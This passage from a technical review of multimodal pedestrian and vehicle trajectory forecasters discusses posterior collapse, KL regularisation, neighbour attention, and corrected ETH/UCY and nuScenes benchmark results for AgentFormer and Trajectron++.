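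*Unsupervised Sampling Promoting for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOsampler, which chooses codes one after another at test time, so the model needs no retraining. It draws half of the samples at random and scores each by its closeness to the model's most likely forecast. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untried code's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. BOsampler chooses each further code for the best combination of high predicted score and high uncertainty, which moves the search towards untried regions.

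Chen and colleagues tested BOsampler on unusual ETH/UCY trajectories, such as turns and U-turns. For Trajectron++, it reduced the closest-of-20 final error to 0.56 m, from 0.71 m with either random or quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. For Social-STGCNN on the Univ set, however, BOsampler's average error was 0.58 m, against 0.57 m for random and 0.45 m for quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. These tests include only cases where the unusual outcome occurred, so they don't measure how often BOsampler proposes a U-turn that doesn't happen. BOsampler also has to decode each new future before it can choose the next code, which would be slow with a step-by-step decoder like AgentFormer's.

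## When the model ignores its latent code or the other agents

Sampling produces different futures only if the decoder maps different codes to different futures, and training does not guarantee this. In posterior collapse, the posterior matches the prior for every example, so the code carries no information and the decoder gives much the same forecast for any code. In social posterior collapse, the code still carries information, but the model ignores the other agents' history.

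### How a code falls out of use

One cause is a decoder flexible enough to model the data without the code. In the earlier example, a pedestrian passes an obstacle at −1 m or +1 m with equal probability. A decoder that outputs a mixture of two narrow Gaussians covers both outcomes without a code and has a log-likelihood of 0.69, the same as the model with a two-valued code. The two-valued code improves the reconstruction term by 0.69 nats but adds 0.69 nats to the KL term, so it doesn't raise the ELBO. With a Gaussian code, whose posterior only approximates the exact one, the ELBO was 0.05, so training favours the decoder that ignores the code.

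Step-by-step decoders are strong in this sense if they sample each position and receive the true previous position in training. The pedestrian's first sideways step then reveals which side she will pass on, and the decoder can predict the later steps without the code. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, point out that earlier sequence models with such decoders tended to ignore their latent variables, and they warn that AgentFormer's decoder could have the same problem. The risk is probably smaller for AgentFormer because it feeds back its own predictions and adds no noise. Without a code, it can therefore produce only one trajectory per history, and the squared error penalises that wherever several futures are possible.

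The KL term can also cause collapse early in training, before the decoder has learned to use the code. A model with only two numbers to learn, m and w, shows how. The outcome y is −1 or +1, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m·y and standard deviation 1, the prior is a standard normal, and the decoder outputs w·z. With squared error and a weight β on the KL term, the expected loss is

(1 − wm)² + w² + βm²/2

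The model is collapsed at w = m = 0, where the derivatives of the loss with respect to w and m are both zero. Changing m has no effect on the error while the decoder ignores the code, and changing w only adds noise while the code is uninformative. Networks start training close to this point because their initial weights are small. If β is above 2, every small change raises the loss and the model stays collapsed. If β is below 2, raising w and m together lowers the loss, but the model leaves the collapsed point slowly at first, and less than half as fast at β = 1 as at β = 0.

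The clearest sign of collapse is a KL term near zero. A collapsed AgentFormer would also produce 20 almost identical futures, because it outputs the mean trajectory for each code. Similarity between samples is a less reliable sign, because models whose decoders add noise can give varied samples even after collapse. It helps to check the KL of each latent dimension separately, because three of a code's 32 numbers may carry information while the other 29 match the prior. However, a KL near zero is correct where the history leaves little doubt about the future, as with a car cruising on an empty road.

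### Gradual weights, floors and a bonus

One remedy is to raise β gradually during training, as Trajectron++ does. Salzmann and colleagues explain that the rising weight shifts the encoding of information from the posterior network to the prior network. They also use a larger β when the input includes a map, because a good value depends on the sizes of the input, the output and the code. Raising β gradually can fix a bad start, but it can't prevent collapse when collapse is the objective's best solution. In the two-number model, a low initial β moves training away from the collapsed point, but w and m shrink back to zero if β later settles above 2.

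A floor on the KL term replaces it with a constant whenever it falls below that constant, so the term doesn't pull the code towards the prior until the code carries more information than the floor. A ceiling stops the term from rising above a constant. The table shows the effect of each, set at 2 nats, on three models of the pedestrian and the obstacle. The third model is the earlier example with codes at z = ±5, which a standard normal prior almost never produces.

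| Model | Reconstruction | KL | ELBO | With floor | With ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code | −1.42 | 0 | −1.42 | −3.42 | −1.42 |
| Uses a two-valued code | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.62 | 0.69 |
| Codes far from the prior | 1.38 | 14.3 | −12.9 | −12.9 | −0.62 |

The floor widens the second model's lead over the first from 2.11 to 2.80 nats, because using the code no longer adds an extra penalty. The ceiling does nothing against collapse. It also lifts the third model above the first, although the third would be useless at test time. Because the ceiling keeps the KL term constant above 2, no gradient pulls the codes back towards the prior.

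Yuan and colleagues write that they "clip the maximum value of the KL term" to 2 in both the CVAE and the trajectory sampler. They probably mean a floor, although the wording describes a ceiling. A floor is a standard way to prevent posterior collapse, whereas a ceiling would switch off the KL term just when the codes had moved too far from the prior.

A floor on the KL term would also reduce the penalty for redundant codes in AgentFormer's joint forecasts. At the crossing, encoding who goes first in all three agents' codes adds 2.08 nats to the KL term, compared with 0.69 if only one code holds it, and this difference weakly discourages the redundancy. A floor of 2 nats on the sum over agents shrinks the difference to 0.08 nats, and the same floor on the average per agent removes it.

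Trajectron++ adds a third remedy, the bonus for mutual information between the history x and the code. Salzmann and colleagues estimate it from the prior network's output over a training batch:

I = H( average of p(z | x) ) − average of H( p(z | x) )

H is the entropy, which is highest when all codes are equally likely. If two histories each give codes A and B a probability of one half, the bonus is zero. If one history always leads to A and the other to B, the bonus is 0.69. The bonus, which has a weight of 1.0, therefore rewards a prior that puts most of its probability on a few codes for each history, and on different codes for different histories.

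This protection is weaker than it looks. The objective comes from InfoVAE, a method for autoencoders without a condition. There, x is the item the model has to reconstruct, so the bonus directly rewards an informative code. In Trajectron++, x is the history, which the decoder receives anyway, so the model could still get the whole bonus with a decoder that ignores the code. The bonus can also make the prior overconfident. Suppose neither of two histories helps predict whether the outcome is A or B, but the prior assigns 0.9 to A after one and 0.9 to B after the other. The bonus rises by 0.37 nats and the average KL term by 0.51, so the change worsens the objective at β = 1 but improves it at β = 0.5. Salzmann and colleagues' ablations vary the dynamics model, the map and the robot's plan, but don't isolate the effect of the bonus.

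### How many of Trajectron++'s codes matter

Unused codes are not always a failure, because the designer may have provided too many. *Evidential Sparsification of Multimodal Latent Spaces in Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Itkina et al., 2020) introduces a way to find the redundant codes in a trained network. For each input, the method computes a weight for every code from the features that reach the network's last layer. A positive weight is evidence for that code, and a negative weight is evidence against it. *Evidential Softmax for Sparse Multimodal Distributions in Deep Generative Models* (2021) explains that this approach can distinguish a code with conflicting evidence from a code with none, which ordinary probabilities can't do.

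The evidential method keeps the codes with direct evidence and gives the others a probability of exactly zero. It needs no retraining and no hand-set threshold. Itkina and colleagues compared it with sparsemax, another function that sets small probabilities to zero, on image generation and pedestrian forecasting. Sparsemax lost some distinct outcomes, while the evidential method kept them and still left far fewer codes than a softmax.

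Ivanovic and colleagues cite this analysis for the finding that only 2 to 12 of Trajectron++'s 25 codes matter. Two equally likely codes can convey at most 0.69 nats about the future and twelve can convey 2.48, compared with 3.22 for all 25. Pruning the other codes saves computation, since the full distribution requires one decoder run per code. A planner should still be careful with pruning, because removing a code that covers a rare event, such as a child running into the road, would hardly change average performance.

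### Why a model can skip the neighbours

Tang and colleagues studied forecasters in which a network summarises the histories of each agent and its neighbours, and a decoder turns that summary and the agent's latent code into a trajectory, separately for each agent. They identified a weakness in the training task, in which the model reconstructs a future that already shows the effect of the interaction.

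Suppose a car approaches the crossing in half of the recordings. The pedestrian waits 95% of the time when a car approaches and walks 95% of the time when none does. During training, the posterior network receives her true future and always picks the right code, "wait" or "walk", so the decoder can reconstruct her path without any information about the car. At test time, the prior has to pick the code. If it also ignores the car, then in scenes where a car approaches, half of the samples show her stepping out in front of it, ten times the true rate.

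In the ELBO, only the KL term penalises a prior that ignores the car. The term averages 0.69 nats if the prior ignores the car and 0.20 if it takes the car into account, so the loss differs by 0.49β, or 0.0025 nats at β = 0.005. Tang and colleagues argue that lowering β, the usual treatment for ordinary collapse, may therefore just let the model take more information from the recorded future. In this example, a floor of 2 nats on the KL term would remove the difference entirely, because both values lie below it. AgentFormer's variety loss would still penalise a prior that ignores the car, because it scores futures decoded from the prior's codes.

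A variational autoencoder (VAE) with a fixed prior has a further incentive to ignore neighbours. Its average KL term equals the mutual information between agent i's code and everything the posterior network receives. With xᵢ for the agent's own history, yᵢ for its future and x for everyone's history,

I(zᵢ ; x, yᵢ) ≥ I(zᵢ ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

so reading the neighbours' histories can only raise the penalty. Making the prior depend on the history, as a CVAE does, removes this incentive, since the KL term then charges only for information from the future.

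Tang and colleagues add an auxiliary prediction task to encourage the model to use the neighbours. A second decoder shares the CVAE's history encoder and prior but receives codes from the prior during both training and testing. It never has access to the true future, so it can reduce its squared error only by using the history, including the neighbours'. Sohn and colleagues had earlier trained a CVAE together with a network that uses prior codes, but with one decoder for both. Tang and colleagues found that sharing the decoder made the forecasts less diverse.

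### Sparse attention as a detector

Ordinary attention can't show whether a model ignores an agent, because the softmax gives every agent a weight above zero. Tang and colleagues replaced it with 1.5-entmax, which turns a list of scores s into weights

pᵢ = ( max(sᵢ/2 − τ, 0) )²

where τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 2 and 0, which the first section used for two pedestrians and a parked van, the softmax gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Under 1.5-entmax, τ is 0.29 and the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and exactly 0. The van then has no influence on the output.

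The Agent Ratio is the share of surrounding vehicles with an attention weight above zero. If the target vehicle has ten neighbours and the model attends to three, the ratio is 30%. A good forecaster needn't reach 100%, since most vehicles in a scene may be irrelevant, but a ratio near zero over a whole dataset suggests that the model is ignoring the other agents. The model uses only one round of message passing, because with several rounds an agent with zero weight could still influence the forecast indirectly through another agent.

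Tang and colleagues trained each of three versions five times on Argoverse. The table gives the average Agent Ratio and final error on the validation set, which comes from different parts of the cities than the training set.

| Model | Neighbours attended to | FDE, one forecast | FDE, closest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fixed prior | 1.3% | 4.17 m | 2.33 m |
| CVAE | 0.4% | 3.85 m | 2.09 m |
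| CVAE with auxiliary task | 28.5% | 3.52 m | 1.98 m |

The auxiliary task revived attention to the neighbours, but the amount varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points. Switching to a CVAE accounted for 0.24 m of the 0.35 m improvement in the last column, although the CVAE attended even less to the neighbours. So the Argoverse figures alone don't show a strong link between accuracy and the use of interaction.

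The INTERACTION dataset provides a better test. At its intersections, the plain CVAE attended to 0.2% of neighbours and the remedied model to 16%, yet the final error of the closest of six predictions was almost the same, 0.68 m and 0.70 m. Tang and colleagues explain that driving at an intersection depends mostly on its layout, which the map supplies. On highway merges, where the map helps less, the remedy reduced the error from 0.40 m to 0.32 m.

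At locations absent from training, one trained copy of the CVAE had a final error of 4.22 m, and one of the remedied model had 2.70 m. Another copy that had trained with the auxiliary task but still attended to only 0.4% of neighbours had an error of 3.39 m. The last two copies share a design but differ in attention, so comparing them gives the strongest evidence that using the neighbours improved the forecasts, although it rests on a single pair of training runs.

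### No gain on pedestrians

On ETH/UCY, the VAE attended to 35% of neighbours, the CVAE to 71% and the remedied model to 63%. Their final errors, measured on the closest of 20 predictions, were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 m respectively. On the Univ set, the VAE attended to almost no neighbours but had the lowest error, 0.55 m against 0.63 m for both other models.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the data. Pedestrians in open spaces can change direction quickly, so what others did two seconds ago is of little help in predicting their next steps. The explanation is plausible, and they support it with AgentFormer's attention maps, in which other agents' past positions receive little weight. Yuan and colleagues point out that attention in the maps concentrates on the moments when neighbouring pedestrians turned. Neither reading settles how much the neighbours affect AgentFormer's forecasts, since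 the size of a softmax weight may not reflect its effect on the output.

The Agent Ratio also has limits. When Tang and colleagues removed the lanes from the highway-merging graphs, all three models had similar ratios. The remedied model remained as accurate as before, but the VAE's accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the VAE was still making poor use of neighbouring agents.

They suggest that discrete codes, as in Trajectron++, may prevent social collapse, because a code with few values can't describe a whole trajectory and the decoder needs the history for the rest. They did not test this. In the crossing example, a code with only two values is enough for the model to ignore the car, so a small code can't fully prevent the collapse.

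### Replacing the neighbours with noise

Another way to test whether a model uses neighbouring agents is to train it without the real ones. Boucaud, Aloise and Saunier (2021), in *Soft Attention*, rebuilt three pedestrian forecasters that use attention over neighbours: Social-BiGAT, Social Ways and VAIN. They trained each with squared error to output a single forecast, then trained it again with a random number of random tracks in place of the real neighbours.

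Each model has one part for the pedestrian's own track and one for the neighbours. In a second experiment, they started from the normally trained models and multiplied each part's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, with a small penalty that encouraged the gates to close. In all three models, the neighbours' gate closed while the gate for the pedestrian's own track stayed open. The table gives the average displacement error on ETH/UCY over five runs.

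| Model | Real neighbours | Random neighbours | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-BiGAT | 0.69 m | 0.65 m | 0.62 m |
| Social Ways | 0.66 m | 0.63 m | 0.62 m |
| VAIN | 0.63 m | 0.62 m | 0.59 m |

None of the models got worse without real neighbours. The error fell with the penalty, perhaps because the models trained for longer. If the penalty had closed a slightly useful gate, the error should have risen. A rule that keeps each pedestrian at constant velocity had a lower error than any of the models, at 0.56 m.

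Boucaud and colleagues found attention over neighbours useless in three models trained to output one forecast on data where most people walk in straight lines. This result doesn't carry over to vehicles merging on a highway, where Tang and colleagues measured a gain. The benefit also doesn't always show up in displacement error. In ILVM, it showed up mainly as fewer collisions.

Boucaud and colleagues recommend longer forecasts on richer data, such as drone recordings of German intersections. Yuan and colleagues report no noise test for AgentFormer, but its design makes it easy to run one by replacing the other agents' tokens with random tracks, retraining, and comparing the errors.

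## Measured results against recurrent and graph-based forecasters

Two mistakes complicate the comparison between AgentFormer and earlier forecasters. A bug in AgentFormer's code made its first published prediction errors too low, and a fault in data preparation did the same for Trajectron++, its closest competitor.

On ETH/UCY, the corrected AgentFormer paper reports these errors for the closest of 20 samples, as ADE / FDE in metres: 0.23 / 0.39 for AgentFormer, 0.19 / 0.41 for Trajectron++ and 0.58 / 1.18 for Social GAN. Trajectron++ appears to have the lower average error and AgentFormer the slightly lower final error, but only AgentFormer's row is corrected, and the Trajectron++ row is still affected by the faulty data.

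### AgentFormer's normalisation bug

At ICCV 2021, Yuan and colleagues reported that AgentFormer had an average error of 0.18 and a final error of 0.29 on ETH/UCY. They later announced in the code repository that they had found a normalisation bug. Fixing it raised the average error by 28% and the final error by 34%.

Yuan and colleagues don't explain in the notice what the bug was. Normalising usually means shifting, rotating or rescaling the coordinates before they reach the network, and a mistake there can make the task easier or distort the scale of the errors.

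The fix raised the error on the ETH test set from 0.26 / 0.39 to 0.45 / 0.75 but hardly changed it on Univ and Zara2. ETH accounts for about four fifths of the rise in the average across the five test sets. It is also the least crowded of the five, averaging 1.4 pedestrians per recorded sequence.

At least one online leaderboard still lists AgentFormer's old figure alongside the newer one, giving 0.18 and 0.23 under slightly different names for the same benchmark.

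### Future positions in Trajectron++'s inputs

Trajectron++ receives each pedestrian's position, velocity and acceleration. ETH/UCY contains only positions, so the preprocessing code has to calculate the other two. It used a standard numerical gradient, which estimates the velocity at each step from the positions before and after it:

vᵗ = (xᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ⁻¹) / (2Δt)

At the end of a track there is no later position, and the function switches to the last two positions instead. Running it on the history alone would therefore have been safe. But the code ran it on whole tracks before separating the history from the future, so the last observed velocity v⁰ depended on x¹, the first position the model was supposed to predict. The code then applied the same function to the velocities to get accelerations:

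a⁰ = (v¹ − v⁻¹) / (2Δt) = (x² − 2x⁰ + x⁻²) / (4Δt²)

This brings in x², the second future position.

Suppose two pedestrians have walked at 1.2 m/s and were at −0.96, −0.48 and 0 m at the last three observed steps, 0.4 seconds apart. One keeps walking and the other stops abruptly.

| | Next two positions | v⁰ from the faulty code | a⁰ from the faulty code | v⁰ and a⁰ from the past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
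| Keeps walking | 0.48, 0.96 m | 1.2 m/s | 0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s, 0 m/s² |
| Stops | 0, 0 m | 0.6 m/s | −1.5 m/s² | 1.2 m/s, 0 m/s² |

The two histories are identical, so a forecaster that sees only the histories can't tell the pedestrians apart. A forecaster given the faulty inputs can, and it can also recover both future positions exactly by rearranging the two formulas. On ETH/UCY, those positions cover 0.8 of the 4.8 seconds to be forecast. They also reveal the start of any turn or stop, which helps with the remaining ten steps.

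Users reported the problem in issues 26, 40 and 53 of the Trajectron++ repository. Its developers have since fixed the code, but other projects had already copied the faulty version. In *Issues in dataset preprocessing and ADE/FDE results*, InhwanBae (2022) traced odd results from another forecaster, DisDis, to data code from an older branch of Trajectron++. After correcting the code and retraining both models, InhwanBae still found DisDis ahead of Trajectron++, and the DisDis developers replaced their published results.

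*MGF* (2024), which introduces a forecaster with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior, lists corrected scores for Trajectron++ and the diffusion forecaster MID, citing issue 53 as the reason. Its corrected score for Trajectron++ is 0.31 / 0.52. Weng and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ with a corrected version of the code and got 0.316 / 0.548.

### ETH/UCY after both corrections

| Forecaster | First published ADE / FDE | Corrected or rerun ADE / FDE |
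|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.58 / 1.18 | 0.53 / 1.07 (Weng and colleagues) |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.76 (Liu and Olaverri-Monreal) |
| STGAT | 0.43 / 0.83 | |
| Trajectron++ | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.52 (*MGF*), 0.32 / 0.55 (Weng and colleagues) |
| AgentFormer | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.39 (Yuan and colleagues) |

The Social GAN result of 0.58 / 1.18 is for the version without pooling, but many later tables list 0.61 / 1.21, the result for the version with pooling.

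Trajectron++ still clearly outperforms the earlier recurrent and graph-based models, though by less than first reported. Its apparent lead over AgentFormer in average error was due to the data leak. With leak-free data, AgentFormer's average error is about 26% lower than Trajectron++'s, and its final error is 25 to 28% lower. AgentFormer has the lower error on all five test sets by both measures, so the result doesn't depend on the ETH set.

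It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the transformer, because AgentFormer also has a trained trajectory sampler, while Trajectron++ draws its 20 futures at random. When Bae and colleagues added their trained sampler to a leak-free Trajectron++, its average error fell from 0.305 to 0.258 m, closing about two thirds of the gap to AgentFormer's 0.23 m. The remaining difference of roughly 10% includes the effects of everything else that differs between the two models, such as Trajectron++'s discrete codes versus AgentFormer's Gaussian ones, and the variety loss in AgentFormer's training.

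The sampler also spreads AgentFormer's forecasts more widely. *MGF* reports that the endpoints of two forecasts for the same pedestrian are on average 2.62 m apart for AgentFormer, 1.37 m for Trajectron++ and 1.31 m for Social GAN. A large spread isn't good in itself. On the ETH set, AgentFormer's endpoints are 4.56 m apart on average, while someone walking at 1.2 m/s covers only 5.8 m in the whole forecast. Some of the forecasts must therefore involve sharp turns or large changes of speed, which may be rare in practice.

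### nuScenes

On nuScenes the corrected results put the two forecasters almost level. The table gives errors in metres over six seconds for vehicles.

| Forecaster | ADE, closest of 5 | ADE, closest of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| AgentFormer | 1.86 | 1.45 |

AgentFormer's final errors are 3.89 m with 5 samples and 2.86 m with 10. It leads in average error by 1% with 5 samples and 4% with 10. The 1% lead could easily be chance, since Féry's copies of AgentFormer differed by up to 2% across random seeds.

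It is unclear whether the leak also affected the Trajectron++ scores in this table, but there is reason to doubt the model's other nuScenes results. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023), which adds a smoothness penalty to the model's attention, also reports retraining the original with the public code and published settings. The errors differed substantially from those Salzmann and colleagues had reported, with a large gap for pedestrians. The study does not identify the cause and recommends further investigation.

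One published figure looks like the result of a leak. Salzmann and colleagues report an error of 0.07 m for vehicles one second ahead, against 0.32 m for a rule that keeps each vehicle at constant velocity. At two samples per second, the two leaked positions would lie half a second and one second ahead. If the nuScenes preprocessing had the same fault, the model's input would have included the position it was being tested on.

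### What the joint sequence and the agent-aware weights contribute

Yuan and colleagues tested versions of AgentFormer without the agent-aware weights, and without the joint sequence as well. The figures are for ETH/UCY.

| Version | ADE / FDE |
|---|---|
| Separate transformers for interactions and for time | 0.26 / 0.47 |
| One joint sequence, ordinary attention | 0.27 / 0.47 |
| One joint sequence, agent-aware attention | 0.23 / 0.39 |

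Flattening the agents and times into one sequence did not reduce the error by itself, and the same was true on nuScenes. This agrees with Scene Transformer's experiment, where attention over all agents and times at once raised the error slightly. The error fell only with the agent-aware weights, which reduced the average error by 15% and the final error by 17%.

The joint sequence may still be useful. A separate temporal transformer, like STAR's, automatically preserves each agent's identity. Flattening with ordinary attention loses identity but allows direct comparisons between one agent's past and another's, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The versions in the first and last rows both preserve identity, so the fairest estimate of the benefit of direct comparison is the difference between them, which is 0.03 m in average error and 0.08 m in final error.

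Yuan and colleagues give no error bars, so readers need an estimate of the noise from another source. Given Féry's estimate of 2%, the differences between the full model and the other two are probably real, but the 0.01 m difference between the first two rows is too small to interpret.

In their notice about the bug, Yuan and colleagues don't mention whether they reran the ablations after fixing it. If they didn't, the errors of the reduced versions are probably too low, like those of the original full model, and the agent-aware weights reduce error more than the table suggests. The conclusion about flattening is safer, because it rests on a comparison of two reduced versions that presumably ran on the same code.

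Another version removed the joint latents, so that an agent's code no longer influenced the forecasts for the others. It was less accurate than the full model. But displacement error is a poor measure of the effect of joint latents. In the similar test on ILVM, the effect was mainly on collisions, which Yuan and colleagues did not count.

### Scoring whole scenes

JADE and JFDE replace the best sample for each agent with the best sample for the whole scene. With N agents, T steps and K samples, and with ŷₙᵗ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the position that sample k gives agent n at step t, the two average errors are

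ADE = (1/NT) Σₙ minₖ Σₜ ‖ŷₙᵗ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₙᵗ‖

JADE = (1/NT) minₖ Σₙ Σₜ ‖ŷₙᵗ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₙᵗ‖

The only difference is the order of the minimum and the sum over agents. JFDE changes FDE in the same way. Take two agents and two samples with these average errors:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Mean for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m |
| Sample 2 | 1.0 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |

ADE is calculated with agent A's error from the first sample and agent B's from the second, which gives 0.2 m. JADE must be calculated from one sample for both agents, and both samples average 0.6 m, so JADE is 0.6 m. The joint error (JADE) can never be lower than the marginal error (ADE), and the two are equal when a scene has only one agent.

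Weng and colleagues scored nine forecasters this way on ETH/UCY, including these four:

| Forecaster | ADE / FDE | JADE / JFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.528 / 1.067 | 0.589 / 1.212 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 / 0.548 | 0.445 / 0.874 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 / 0.393 | 0.384 / 0.749 |
| Joint AgentFormer | 0.245 / 0.414 | 0.357 / 0.672 |

Joint errors are about twice the marginal ones for some of the most accurate models, including AgentFormer, whose final error rises by 91%. This doubling has been described as general, but Trajectron++'s average error rises by only 41%, and Social GAN's by 12%. A small rise doesn't necessarily mean the forecast scenes are consistent, since a model that produced the same forecast 20 times would have identical marginal and joint errors.

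AgentFormer keeps its lead over Trajectron++ by the joint measures, but the lead in average error shrinks from 26% to 14%.

Joint error tends to rise with the number of people in a scene, for a reason that has little to do with interaction. On the ETH set, AgentFormer's average error rises only from 0.451 to 0.482 m when scored jointly. On Univ, with about 26 people per sequence, it rises from 0.254 to 0.622 m. Suppose that 25 people in a plaza each independently go left or right. There are 2²⁵ combinations, about 34 million, so none of 20 samples is likely to get all 25 people right, even if the model's distribution is exactly correct. Weng and colleagues take high joint errors as evidence that forecasters model interactions poorly, but in crowds part of the error comes from the number of possible combinations. This effect matters less when comparing models on the same scenes.

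The third measure, the collision rate, is the share of agents whose predicted path collides with another agent's path in the same sample. Weng and colleagues count a collision when the stretches that two agents cover during the same time step come within 20 cm of each other. The printed formula compares these stretches, not the agents' positions at the same instant. If two people walk in single file, 0.6 m apart, at 1.2 m/s, then in one step of 0.4 seconds the follower moves from 0 to 0.48 m and the leader from 0.6 to 1.08 m. The stretches are 12 cm apart, so this counts as a collision even though the people stay 0.6 m apart. This may be why 2.8% of the real pedestrians who follow or lead someone are counted as colliding in the recordings, compared with 0.5% of all pedestrians.

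### AgentFormer with a joint loss

Joint AgentFormer keeps AgentFormer's network and its variety loss, which picks the best sample for each agent. Weng and colleagues add a second term that penalises only the best sample for the whole scene, and they use it to train both the CVAE and the trajectory sampler.

The change reduced JADE by 7% and JFDE by 10%, and raised the marginal errors by about 5%. The largest gain was on the Hotel set, which has fewer than three people per sequence, where JADE fell by 22% and JFDE by 30%. In Zara2, with about six people per sequence, JFDE fell by 18%. In Univ, the densest set, JADE fell by 5%. These results only partly support the paper's suggestion that the gains are larger in busy scenes.

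To find out which part of the training was responsible, they tried other combinations of the two loss terms:

| Loss in CVAE training | Loss in sampler training | JADE / JFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Marginal | 0.384 / 0.749 | 6.3% |
| Marginal | Joint | 0.365 / 0.694 | 6.4% |
| Joint | Joint | 0.386 / 0.734 | 5.1% |
| Both | Joint | 0.358 / 0.672 | 5.3% |
| Both | Both | 0.357 / 0.672 | 5.4% |

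About 70% of the improvement in JADE comes from changing only the sampler's training. That change didn't affect the collision rate, because choosing better latent codes doesn't make the decoder coordinate the agents. Collisions fell only when the joint term was part of the CVAE's training. The version trained on the joint term alone had the fewest collisions, but its JADE was no better than the original AgentFormer's. Weng and colleagues think the joint problem may be too hard to learn without the easier marginal term.

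The headline 16% reduction in collisions is less certain than the result on joint error. Weng and colleagues calculate two collision rates, one averaged over all 20 samples and one for the sample with the lowest JADE. The caption and column heading of their main table list these rates in opposite orders. For Joint AgentFormer, the first rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, while the second rose from 14.8% to 15.9%.

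Their text and other tables treat the first rate as the average over samples. But they also argue that the sample closest to the recording should have fewer collisions than the average sample, and the first rate is lower than the second for every model on ETH/UCY. If the caption is correct, the closest sample improved and the average over samples got slightly worse. Under either labeling, one of the two rates rose. The real pedestrians had a collision rate of 0.5%, so all the forecasters predict far too many collisions.

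Weng and colleagues also sorted the pedestrians by type of interaction. The collision rate they call the mean fell from 10.3% to 8.4% for people walking in groups and from 20.1% to 18.0% for people who had to avoid someone. Like Yuan and colleagues, they give no error bars.

### Constant velocity

All of these models should at least beat a rule that needs no training. The Stanford AI Lab says that simple equations of motion sometimes outperform state-of-the-art methods, and there is good evidence for this on ETH/UCY.

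The result depends on which simple rule one uses. The "linear" baseline in many ETH/UCY tables, including the one by Salzmann and colleagues, extends a straight line fitted to the observed positions. Its error is 0.79 / 1.59, higher than that of any neural forecaster in the tables above. Extending the pedestrian's current velocity works much better, and Boucaud and colleagues measured an average error of 0.56 m for this rule.

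Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s for the first three intervals of her observed track, then stands still for the other four. The constant-velocity rule predicts that she will stay where she is. The fitted line predicts that she will keep moving at 0.49 m/s, which puts her 2.7 m from where she is standing by the end of the forecast. Papers that compare their models only with the fitted line are using a weak baseline.

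The constant-velocity model's single straight-line forecast had an error of 0.56 m, slightly lower than the 0.58 m for the closest of Social GAN's 20 forecasts. STGAT, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer all did better than 0.56 m, but their errors also come from the closest of 20 forecasts, and these results don't show how much of their advantage would remain with a single forecast.

Neural networks have more information to use when forecasting vehicles, because the map and the other agents can help explain why cars turn and brake. On nuScenes, Salzmann and colleagues report final errors for the constant-velocity rule of 1.70 m after three seconds and 2.73 m after four. Trajectron++ has errors of 1.14 m and 2.20 m, which are 33% and 19% lower. Its relative advantage is largest at one second, although one would expect it to grow with time as more cars reach their turns. This is another hint that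 the model had information about the first second of the forecast period, but a good estimate of the current acceleration would also help most at short range.

### A robot and a signalised junction

Liu and Olaverri-Monreal tested two forecasters, Social-STGCNN and the same network with a CVAE added, on pedestrians tracked by a mobile robot on a university campus in Linz. Both had been trained on ETH/UCY and received no further training. The robot's tracks are shorter and noisier than those in ETH/UCY, and people drop out of view. The scores are for the closest of 20 samples.

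| Model | ETH/UCY, ADE / FDE | Robot data, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 1.55 |
| Social-STGCNN with a CVAE | 0.45 / 0.60 | 1.01 / 1.29 |

Average errors more than doubled for both models. On the benchmark, the CVAE did not change the average error but reduced the final error by 21%. On the robot data, it slightly raised the average error but reduced the final error by 17%.

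Liu and Olaverri-Monreal see this as more robust prediction of endpoints, which matters for avoiding collisions. Their plots suggest that part of the gain may come from the CVAE's wider predicted distribution, which makes it more likely that one of 20 samples lands near the true endpoint even if the distribution's centre is no better placed. They acknowledge that best-of-K scoring favours models with varied outputs and leave likelihood scores to future work. They also compared three sizes of latent code on the ETH test set and kept the best, so the benchmark figure for that set is a little optimistic. The final error on ETH was 0.93 m with the chosen size and 1.10 and 1.07 m with the other two, all lower than the 1.23 m from their rerun of plain Social-STGCNN.

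The junction simulation by Ranjan and colleagues is a harder test for a forecaster, which must keep building on its own predictions until each vehicle leaves the scene. 15% of vehicles ran a red light, and about 20% failed to move off when the light was green and nothing blocked them. The threshold for failing to move off was lenient, since only vehicles moving slower than half a metre per second counted as failures.

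In the improved model, which knows each vehicle's position along its route, the two failures occurred on different sides of the junction:

| Approach | Vehicles | Ran a red light | Stalled at green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 348 | 152 | 4 |
| Eastbound | 319 | 0 | 111 |
| Northbound | 359 | 0 | 82 |

Westbound vehicles tended to go, while the others tended to wait. A model that had learned that vehicles obey the light would not be expected to make opposite errors on different approaches. It seems instead to have learned a default behavior for each approach, with too little influence from the state of the light. Ranjan and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and the experiment can't confirm it.

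Another measure was the number of close encounters, in which two vehicles would collide within four seconds if neither changed speed or course. The count was 1,041 for the baseline and 1,047 for the improved model, so better information about position did not reduce close encounters. There is no count for the original simulated traffic, so it is hard to know how many of these encounters are normal driving near a junction.

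Both models fed their most likely output back into the simulator at every step, so the 25 codes never produced a range of futures and the test measured only the quality of that output.

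## Ways of producing several futures without a CVAE

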